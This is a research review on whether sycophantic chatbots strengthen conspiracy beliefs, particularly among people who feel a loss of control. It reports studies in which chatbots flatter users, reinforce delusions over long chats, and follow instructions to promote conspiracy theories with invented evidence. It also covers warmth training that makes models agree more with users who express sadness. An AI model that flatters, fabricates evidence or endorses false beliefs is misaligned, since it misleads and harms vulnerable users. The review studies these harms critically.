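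*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the third experiment separated the effect of facts from that of validation. Some of the affirming and challenging chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When both chatbots supplied facts, people who had used the affirming one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had used the challenging one. There was no such difference when neither supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same applies to the warehouse worker, telling her she is probably right will affect her belief less than listing four companies caught doing what she suspects.

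### Quarrels

Cheng and colleagues found larger effects in experiments about conflicts between people. In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined being the person the Reddit forum had judged to be at fault in a quarrel, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

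| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" (1–7) | Willingness to make amends (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the average among people who received endorsement minus the average among those who received criticism. Neither using a neutral tone nor labeling the reply as AI-written significantly reduced these effects. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

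There was no neutral group, so endorsement may have made people more sure of themselves, criticism may have made them less sure, or both. The early experiments on control had the same weakness when they compared remembered helplessness with remembered control. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often interpreted one as agreement. A chatbot that avoids taking a position on the worker's theory may therefore still seem to her to endorse it.

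### Decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination, compared with using no chatbot. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked for a few minutes to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or to a version that the researchers had instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

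The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who used no chatbot. It also made their answers more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

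In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user. People who used it ended up about as polarised as people who used no chatbot (−0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.34), so the extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the ordinary chatbot. Supporting arguments again mattered more than praise, since their share predicted the results better than the amount of flattery did.

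These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. An agreeing chatbot can leave people more convinced than a critical one would, but if it mentions considerations they had overlooked, they can still end up less convinced than if they had not used a chatbot. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports a similar argument by the data editor of the *Financial Times*, that chatbots tend to move users towards mainstream and expert opinion.

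It is less clear how far this reassurance extends to the warehouse worker. A chatbot asked about investing can draw on well-known arguments for both sides, but it may have no information about employers in her city. The participants had also just encountered each decision, whereas she has been thinking about her rejections for months. Experiments in which researchers instruct chatbots to promote conspiracy theories test beliefs more like hers.

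### Do people want a chatbot that agrees?

If users prefer agreement, companies have a commercial reason to provide it. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over ones that challenged them, and saw the agreeable ones as unbiased. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice.

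Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that people rated their more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Both results make sense if people dislike contradiction but find constant approval unhelpful. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots may already be about as agreeable as users want. They also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

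In the Bayesian account, a chatbot's agreement misleads a user because she thinks the chatbot is impartial. People do see agreeable chatbots as unbiased. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, as the account predicts.

### Very long conversations

All of these experiments were short, so we can learn little from them about users who return to the same subject for weeks. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many had come to believe, for instance, that the chatbot was sentient. The researchers used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how much an endorsement by the user or the chatbot raised the odds of another by either of them,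 and how quickly that effect faded.

A statistical model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the data much better than one in which it only echoed the user. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages multiplied the odds that the user's next message would be delusional by about 1.5, and the odds that the chatbot's own next message would be delusional by about 3. The user's messages had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but this effect faded quickly. Once the chatbot had endorsed a delusion, its tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies did more to keep the delusion going than its tendency to follow the user.

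This evidence comes from real users, but it is observational. A worsening illness, or a conversation that stayed on one subject, could make delusional messages from the user and the chatbot cluster together even if neither influenced the other. Mehta and colleagues point out that a controlled experiment would be unethical. Their participants had suffered delusions and donated their chat logs to a study of harm. There was no comparison group of people who stayed well even though their chatbots agreed with them just as much, so the logs cannot show how often prolonged agreement leads to delusion.

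## Experiments in which chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories

Encouraging a person's delusion for weeks would be unethical, but milder experiments are possible. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories in short conversations with people who were unsure about them, and then corrected the false claims. These experiments are the clearest evidence that a chatbot can raise conspiracy belief. But the researchers told their chatbots to persuade people, whereas the warehouse worker's chatbot simply agreed with her.

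### Persuading the undecided

The four studies included 3,996 American adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for both believing and doubting it. A language model condensed the theory into one sentence, and the person rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to argue for the theory (promotion, which the researchers call "bunking") or against it (debunking). In three of the studies, the researchers also told the chatbot to argue as a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence. After the conversation, participants rated the theory again.

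People typically sent four or five messages, and in the first three studies the median conversation lasted less than six minutes. They discussed conspiracy theories about topics such as the Kennedy assassination and the moon landings. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so people whose belief increased nearly always became less accurate.

In Study 1, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Their average belief rating before the conversation was 55. Belief rose by 13.6 points (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) when the chatbot argued for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

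Study 2 repeated the experiment on 814 people with the ordinary GPT-4o. Promotion raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. The ordinary model complied just as readily with instructions to promote conspiracy theories, attempting to do so in 97% of those conversations. In an extreme case, one participant went from 49% to 99% confidence that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, after one short conversation in which the chatbot supplied invented evidence. Study 3 added an instruction to argue accurately, which made promotion much less effective.

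Costello and colleagues report the 13.6-point rise as 1.19 standard deviations. That figure is inflated because they excluded everyone with a firm opinion, which left a standard deviation of only about 11 points. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same rise would be about 0.7 standard deviations, which is still far larger than any effect consistent with the pooled online experiments on control.

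The researchers didn't include a group that discussed an unrelated subject, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups. The gap between promotion and debunking, about 26 points in Study 1, can be measured without one. But the claim that about half of the gap came from promotion assumes that people's beliefs wouldn't have drifted up or down a little whatever the chatbot said.

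### A well-liked persuader

People liked the promoting chatbot better. In Study 1, they gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them something new and gave the debunking chatbot 5.1. They also rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and found it more collaborative, but did not consider it more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking. The pattern was the same in Study 2, but the difference in trust was not quite significant.

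Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a debunking chatbot had to contradict them, while a promoting one could build on what they already thought. Whatever the reason, users can't rely on their impression of a chatbot to tell whether it is misleading them. The worker could finish a misleading conversation feeling she had learned something from a fair-minded adviser.

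Debunking was more likely than promotion to change people's beliefs by a large amount. In Study 1, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the chatbot's direction, compared with 7% in the promotion group. Costello and colleagues conclude that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to abandon one. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because the average participant started slightly above the middle and so had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 65 points but rise by only 35.

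Before leaving, everyone in the promotion group read a notice that the chatbot might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, to 3.2 points below. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft dropped to 10%.

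The new beliefs were therefore easy to correct within minutes. But people who had talked to a debunking chatbot from the beginning ended up 12 or 13 points below their starting level, so the corrected group still believed somewhat more than they probably would have if nobody had misled them. The comparison is rough, because the chatbot that corrected the misled group was meant to correct particular claims, not argue against the whole theory. Ordinary users also aren't told when a chatbot has misled them. And since the researchers had to correct everyone straight away, the experiments can't show how long a promoted belief would have lasted.

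### Four frontier models

In Study 4, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four of the most advanced models at the time, each running with its developer's usual safety settings. This time participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote the theory. The last column is the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who would probably post in its favour.

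| Model | Change in belief | Change in posting for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, openly declined in 15.6%, and promoted it in only about 21%. As a result, people in its promotion group became less convinced of the theory. The other three models tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations.

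When told to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude and Grok therefore moved people slightly further towards conspiracy theories than away from them, while Gemini did the reverse. All three had larger effects than GPT-4o. This may not be entirely because they were newer models, since they also wrote about twice as much per conversation and their participants were younger on average than those in the first two studies.

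This comparison measures how readily a model obeys whoever writes its instructions, not how readily it agrees with a user. A model that refuses an order to promote a theory about the moon landings might still tell the worker that her suspicion sounds right, and one that obeys the order might correct any user who raised the same theory unprompted. The table therefore doesn't rank the models by the danger they pose to her.

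The effects of debunking and promotion differed much more for posting than for belief. Across the four models, debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2. None of the increases after promotion was statistically significant, although Claude's and Grok's came close. Debunking made people less willing to post in favour of the theory even when their private belief hadn't moved towards the chatbot's position.

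Costello and colleagues think that people are more cautious about what they share than about what they believe, partly because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. That would limit how far a promoted theory spreads. Someone like the worker might also become more convinced and tell nobody, so her friends would have no chance to disagree. But the posts were imaginary, and people may behave differently on a real account.

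### Arguing with believers

Researchers first used this method to talk people out of conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested the common view that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. If the worker holds on to her theory because it makes her world orderly, facts about local hiring shouldn't change her mind much. The researchers asked believers to describe a theory and the evidence that had convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still present two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

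In 2026 *Science* warned readers about problems with the study, which it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with complete ratings from 2,044 believers. The average reduction in belief was still about 20% and lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, who co-led the survey on control in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, has also reproduced the results with his students in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

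In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then ran two experiments with 2,193 believers to find out why debunking works. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
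| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. That chatbot still told people their theory was false, but it relied on stories and appeals to empathy, which had little effect. The groups were so small that the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points, so it can't rule out moderate differences between the other versions.

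In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, after a standard debunking conversation. It fell by 1.4 points among people who talked about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. These are large changes for a few minutes' reading, but only 23% of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale finished below it.

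These results count against a strong version of compensatory control theory, in which people hold a conspiracy theory purely for the comfort of an orderly world and ignore facts about whether it is true. They don't refute the theory as a whole, because a belief can meet a psychological need and still respond to evidence.

In a study of 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that debunking by a chatbot reduced belief even when participants thought the chatbot was human. Debunking can also work on theories tied to a believer's politics. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans, with the largest falls among those who had been surest of it. Tailoring the arguments to each person's values was not significantly more effective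 than tailoring the information.

Theories tied to prejudice are a harder test of whether chatbots can reduce conspiracy beliefs. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 13.1 points more than a conversation about working from home did, and by 9.3 points more than a notice that only told people their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The effect was weaker among the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic conspiracy beliefs.

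Rabb and colleagues contacted the participants again five to six weeks later, and 896 replied. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the conversation and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so about 80% of the fall had lasted. But belief had also fallen among people who received no debunking, so some of the lasting fall would probably have happened anyway. The researchers estimate that about 49% of the effect remained.

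### When little is known yet

A chatbot can draw on decades of research about the Kennedy assassination, but it has far less information about last week's news. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested chatbot debunking within days of two shootings. These were the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives, and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

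Debunking conversations reduced people's belief in their own theory about the event by 7.0 points in the first experiment (472 believers) and 7.5 in the second (1,042 believers), compared with conversations about cats and dogs. These effects are roughly half the size of those on older theories. The debunking conversations, which could respond to a person's particular reasons, also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 checked facts about the event.

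In conversations about the attack on Trump, the chatbot used fewer facts than in conversations about classic theories. It spent more time pointing out how much was unknown, asking what evidence would change the person's mind, and recommending reliable sources. It also made mistakes because the events were recent. In 34 conversations during the second experiment, it wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

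The follow-ups measured beliefs about later events, so they show whether people became more sceptical in general rather than whether they kept their new view of the first event. Two months after the Trump experiment, and shortly after a second attempt on his life, people who had received the debunking had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth about that attempt. But a month after the Kirk experiment, debunking made no detectable difference to beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

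The worker's suspicion is more like these theories than like conspiracy theories about the moon landings. It concerns recent events in one city, and a chatbot may find no evidence about them either way. If debunking works on her at all, her belief is more likely to fall by about 7 points than by 15. An honest chatbot also shouldn't try to talk her out of the theory completely, because the theory may be true.

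### From persuasion on command to everyday agreement

The promotion experiments show that a chatbot can strengthen a belief, but they don't measure what happens when an ordinary chatbot affirms a user's belief. The most obvious difference is that researchers told the promoting chatbots to make the most compelling case they could and, in three of the four studies, to invent evidence if it helped. Without such instructions, chatbots usually reject well-known falsehoods, as did the seven models described by Hedrih. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia.

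Those tests used public claims that a model can check, whereas the worker's suspicion is more like the Reddit quarrels. So a chatbot may well agree with her, but probably more weakly than in the experiments, such as with a sentence saying that her suspicion sounds right.

Instructing a chatbot to persuade may matter less than it seems. In *Just the Facts*, informing people reduced belief as much as trying to persuade them did. None of these experiments tested whether the same is true of promoting a conspiracy theory, but if it is, a chatbot could strengthen the worker's belief without being told to, as long as it supplied supporting facts. The experiments on political opinions also suggest that facts matter more than validation.

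The promotion experiments also excluded anyone who had already made up their mind. The worker resembles the participants when she first mentions her suspicion, because she has only begun to wonder. After months of rejections she may be 90% sure, and a chatbot could then raise her rating by at most 10 points. Its agreement could still harm her by taking the place of a correction. When a chatbot gave contrary evidence to believers whose ratings started at about 80, those ratings fell by 11 to 15 points. To measure the harm of a missed correction, researchers would have to compare affirmation with an informative reply as well as with silence.

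Her conversations may also go on for weeks. In Study 1, promotion raised the average participant's belief from 55 to about 69, which multiplies the odds they give the theory by about 1.8. If every conversation had the same effect on the odds, five would take her from 55 to about 96. Later conversations would probably add less, because a single debunking message had most of the effect of a full exchange. This suggests that people take in the main arguments early, and the worker's chatbot would soon run out of new ones. But repeated agreement might keep her belief from fading between conversations, and she might begin to rely on the chatbot more than on people who disagree with her. An experiment lasting a few minutes can't distinguish between these possibilities.

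The promoting chatbots argued for the theory whatever the participant said, whereas a sycophantic chatbot adapts to the user's views. People who already believe the most will therefore tend to receive the most affirmation, so simply comparing users would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it is. Random assignment avoids this problem, but it also removes the feedback between user and chatbot that could make a chatbot's agreement dangerous in everyday use.

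## Whether threatened users are affected more

No published experiment appears to have tested whether threatened people are affected more when a chatbot affirms their conspiracy theory, either by first lowering their sense of control or by comparing people in and out of work. The evidence is indirect. It gives little reason to think that the same reply persuades threatened people more than others, and slightly better reason to think that some chatbots agree more readily with people in distress.

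### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomise people twice. Half would write about a time when they were helpless, and half about something neutral. Half of each group would then talk to a chatbot that affirmed their conspiracy theory. The rest would chat about something unrelated, as in the conversations about cats and dogs that Costello and colleagues used for comparison. Everyone would rate their belief at the very beginning and again at the end. One equation describes the average result in all four groups:

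change in belief = b0 + b1·threat + b2·affirmation + b3·threat×affirmation

"Threat" is 1 for people who wrote about helplessness and 0 for everyone else. "Affirmation" is 1 for people whose chatbot agreed with them and 0 for everyone else. Conspiracy belief changes by b0 in people who received neither. Threat alone adds b1 to that change (the control link), and affirmation alone adds b2 (the affirmation link). In people who received both, belief changes by a further b3 beyond b1 and b2 combined (amplification). A negative b3 would mean that the chatbot's agreement persuades people less when they have lost control.

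The promotion experiments allow a rough estimate of how many people this test would need. In Study 1 by Costello and colleagues, promotion had a 13.6-point effect with a 95% interval of about ±1.45 points, which implies a standard error of 0.74 (1.45 / 1.96). The promotion group had about 546 people (half of 1,092). Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the group size gives a standard deviation of about 17 points for the changes in belief (0.74 × √546).

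Suppose that threat makes the effect of affirmation a fifth larger, which is 2.7 points. The estimate of b3 combines four averages, so with n people per group and a standard deviation of σ, its standard error is 2σ/√n. For 80% power, the true b3 has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero:

n = 4 × (2.8 × σ ÷ b3)² = 4 × (2.8 × 17 ÷ 2.7)² ≈ 1,250

The whole trial would need about 5,000 people, more than Costello and colleagues recruited for their four studies combined.

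This calculation assumes that the four groups are the same size and that changes in belief vary equally in all of them. The second assumption is doubtful. The interval for the debunking group in Study 1 implies a standard deviation of about 24 points, which would raise the required sample to about 2,500 people per group. But beliefs probably change less in people who chat about cats and dogs than in people who discuss their theory, which would lower that number.

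A more important assumption is that an affirming chatbot would be as persuasive as one that researchers told to make the strongest possible case. If simple agreement raised belief by only 4 points, an interaction a fifth that size would be 0.8 points, and detecting it would take about 14,000 people per group. But if losing control doubled a 13.6-point effect, a small trial with 50 people per group could detect the difference.

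The writing task is another weak point because it often fails to lower people's sense of control. When it fails, the study can't test whether losing control amplifies the chatbot's effect. Researchers could instead recruit people who have recently lost their jobs, but these people would also differ from the employed in age, education and many other ways, so b3 would no longer isolate the effect of losing control. A developer could still use it to learn whether unemployed users are easier to mislead.

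The answer also depends on whether the effect is measured in odds or in points. If an affirming reply multiplies everyone's odds by 1.8, roughly the average effect of promotion in Study 1, someone who starts at 50 rises 14 points to 64, while someone who starts at 80 rises only 8 points to 88. So if threatened people start out more suspicious, b3 could be negative in points even though everyone treats the reply as equally strong evidence.

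### How losing control could matter

Losing control could leave someone like the warehouse worker more exposed to an agreeable chatbot in at least six ways, only some of which are amplification.

| Possible effect of losing control | Consequence | Amplification? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger suspicion beforehand | The user starts closer to certainty | No |
| More reliance on what the chatbot tells her | Each reply has more effect | Yes |
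| Less suspicion of flattery | Each reply has more effect | Yes |
| More time spent with chatbots | The user receives more replies | No |
| Fewer people who disagree with her | The belief lasts longer | Only over weeks or months |
| A chatbot that agrees more with distressed users | The user receives stronger affirmation | Only if the chatbot can adapt its replies |

Effects that don't count as amplification could still do more harm than amplification itself. In an invented example, people out of work ask a chatbot about their suspicions twice as often as people with jobs do, and it affirms those suspicions 60% of the time, compared with 50% for people with jobs. People out of work therefore receive 2.4 times as many affirming replies, which would matter much more than a 20% increase in how persuasive each reply is.

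The first effect has the most evidence, since people with money worries hold more conspiracy beliefs on average, although temporary dips in control barely predict later belief. Affirmation may also strengthen the conspiracy beliefs that users bring to their next conversation. In exploratory analyses, Costello and colleagues found that when a chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory, people's belief in theories it hadn't discussed also increased. If the worker's chatbot convinces her that employers are colluding, she may be more likely to suspect the employment office too.

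### Who is easiest to persuade?

Costello and colleagues looked for the most persuadable people in their four studies with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict a larger or smaller effect. They estimated each person's swing, the expected rise in belief after promotion plus the expected fall after debunking. The average swing was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable quarter.

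Among personal characteristics, attitudes to AI predicted the swing best. The swing was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI, and 4.2 points smaller for frequent users of AI. Political identity, conservatism, religiosity, race and age were not reliably associated with it. The swing depended more on the theory than on any of these characteristics. It was 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job, but 18.3 for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, the American air base known from UFO stories.

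The reported characteristics don't include income, employment or perceived control. Education is the closest, since less-educated people tend to earn less. More-educated people swung 1.6 points less (p = 0.042). That difference is small, and the evidence for it is weak because testing about ten characteristics gives around a one in three chance of at least one result that strong, even if none of them matters.

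A large swing doesn't always mean someone is easy to mislead. Women's beliefs swung more than men's, mainly because debunking lowered women's belief more. Women's and men's responses to promotion did not detectably differ. Trust in AI did predict larger belief changes in both directions, so both the benefit of an accurate chatbot and the harm of a misleading one are greater for people who trust chatbots.

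Losing control might increase people's trust in a chatbot, if a confident, knowledgeable chatbot can supply a sense of order as well as a government can. This is speculation, and the failure to replicate the experiment on belief in God is a reason to doubt it. The finding about frequent users suggests that people who turn to a chatbot every evening might instead be harder to persuade. Regular use might teach people to recognise its mistakes, or people who are already harder to persuade might use AI more.

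Experiments on agreeable chatbots have also found little sign of an especially vulnerable group. In the experiments on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues adjusted for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and the average effect of endorsement hardly changed. Their conclusion that anyone can be susceptible goes a little too far, because an average can stay the same after adjustment even if the effect is twice as large in some people as in others.

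Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take such dilemmas to the chatbot as to friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral version (d = 0.19).

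In preregistered analyses, this effect was no larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI. But the study could easily have missed a difference. With about 340 people per group, comparing the half with the weakest social ties to the other half would have detected a difference only about 70% of the time, even if the whole effect had come from the half with the weakest ties. The study also measured where people wanted to get advice and how they felt about other people, rather than conspiracy beliefs, so it can't show whether isolated users would be quicker to believe in a conspiracy.

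### Would a threatened user notice the flattery?

People resist persuasion when they recognise it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) applied this idea in two studies with 3,208 people, some of whom read a general warning that AI can be persuasive before talking to a chatbot about politics. The warning helped protect them from being persuaded. If losing control made people less alert to persuasion, a chatbot's agreement would affect them more.

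But the chatbots in those studies nearly always argued against the participant's position, so people had an obvious sign that someone was trying to change their mind. An agreeable chatbot doesn't give that sign, so the worker could be as alert as anyone and still not see "that sounds right" as an attempt to persuade her.

She might also be more suspicious of the chatbot than her employed neighbour. People in hardship tend to distrust institutions, and chatbots come from some of the world's largest companies. *Suspicious of AI?* reports experiments in which describing AI as more autonomous increased people's conspiracy beliefs about AI, partly by making it seem a greater threat to society. A woman who thinks employers' software rejected her sixty applications may not care whether another piece of software affirms her theory. If so, b3 would be negative.

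Loneliness could have the opposite effect. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use companion chatbots, found that participants came to treat the chatbots' judgments and advice as reliable. One woman, who feared losing her boyfriend, was sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else. Her account shows that someone can depend on a chatbot for advice even if they dislike doing so, but it doesn't show that isolation made her trust the chatbot more.

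### More conversations and fewer objections

People who lose their jobs have more free time and no longer see colleagues, so they may spend more time with a chatbot and hear fewer people disagree with them. There is little evidence that hardship leads to heavier chatbot use. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. One person described depending on AI for about a year while isolated and under personal stress. But people go to such forums because they are worried or in trouble, and the posts are anonymous, so the data can't show whether unemployed people use chatbots more than others do.

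Heavy users often lack support from other people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About a quarter of the users who showed moderate or severe dependence on the chatbot seemed to have no working support, and most had some support but with gaps. These users may have turned to Claude because they were alone, or may have withdrawn from other people as they came to depend on it.

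The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues tested the second possibility. People who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26) and expected that making themselves understood would take more effort (d = 0.18).

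These effects are small, but they suggest that agreement could protect a belief without making it stronger at first. If the worker feels that she has already talked through her suspicion, she may not mention it to the friend who would have told her that the warehouses had stopped hiring. An experiment that measures belief right after one conversation would miss this harm.

It is less clear that repeated agreement makes people steadily more certain. Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, and their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly from session to session. Only their sense that the chatbot understood them grew. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. This is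 mildly reassuring because the worker's theory also assigns blame.

However, participants in the three-week trial chose from a list of 16 topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier sessions. The trial therefore did not test what happens when someone raises the same suspicion every night with a chatbot that remembers it. Such a person may also prefer a sycophantic chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled versions, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

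### Chatbots and sad users

A chatbot could strengthen conspiracy beliefs more in people out of work than in people with jobs, even if both groups responded identically to the same words, if it agreed more with users who seemed unhappy. The best evidence on whether chatbots do this comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers further trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on replies that they had rewritten in a warmer style. They then gave the original and warm versions the same factual questions, including 125 that tested whether a model would promote conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

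The warm versions had an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals on unmodified questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, such as feeling down about everything lately, and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

The researchers also trained three of the models on replies in a cold, concise style. These versions were mostly about as accurate as the originals or better, so the extra errors came from the warmth rather than from further training itself. On the disinformation questions, warmth raised the error rate by 5.4 percentage points. This increase was smaller than on medical questions, but large relative to the originals' low error rate.

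The most relevant test for the worker is one in which the user states a mistaken belief. In that test, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' across all kinds of message, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. So warmth made models more likely to agree with a wrong belief, but emotion seems to have added little to that effect. The 12.1-point figure averages sadness with anger and happiness, so the effect of sadness alone could be larger.

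The researchers had deliberately made these models warmer, so the results don't show that every chatbot defers to unhappy users. The questions also had known answers. The worker's distress might influence a model's reply more when it has no facts about hiring in her city to constrain its answer. None of the added sentences mentioned losing a job or feeling helpless, although messages that did would be easy to test.

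This possibility makes b3 harder to interpret. If both groups in a trial talked to an ordinary chatbot and the threatened group changed more, threatened people might have been easier to persuade, or their messages might have sounded sad and drawn stronger agreement. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving everyone the same replies or by measuring how strongly each reply affirmed the theory.

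### Distorted beliefs in ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often a chatbot endorses seriously distorted beliefs in everyday use. They used conversations from one week in December 2025 and, to protect users' privacy, had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one instead of reading it themselves. Claude separately rated potential distortion in users' beliefs, in their moral judgments, and in the actions they left to the chatbot as absent, mild, moderate or severe. A severe distortion of belief meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information. One example in its instructions was telling a user that they were right about a government plot.

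Such severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. At the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. The rate for conspiracy theories alone must be lower, because the total also covers matters such as users' claims to be prophets. Among moderate and severe cases, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling.

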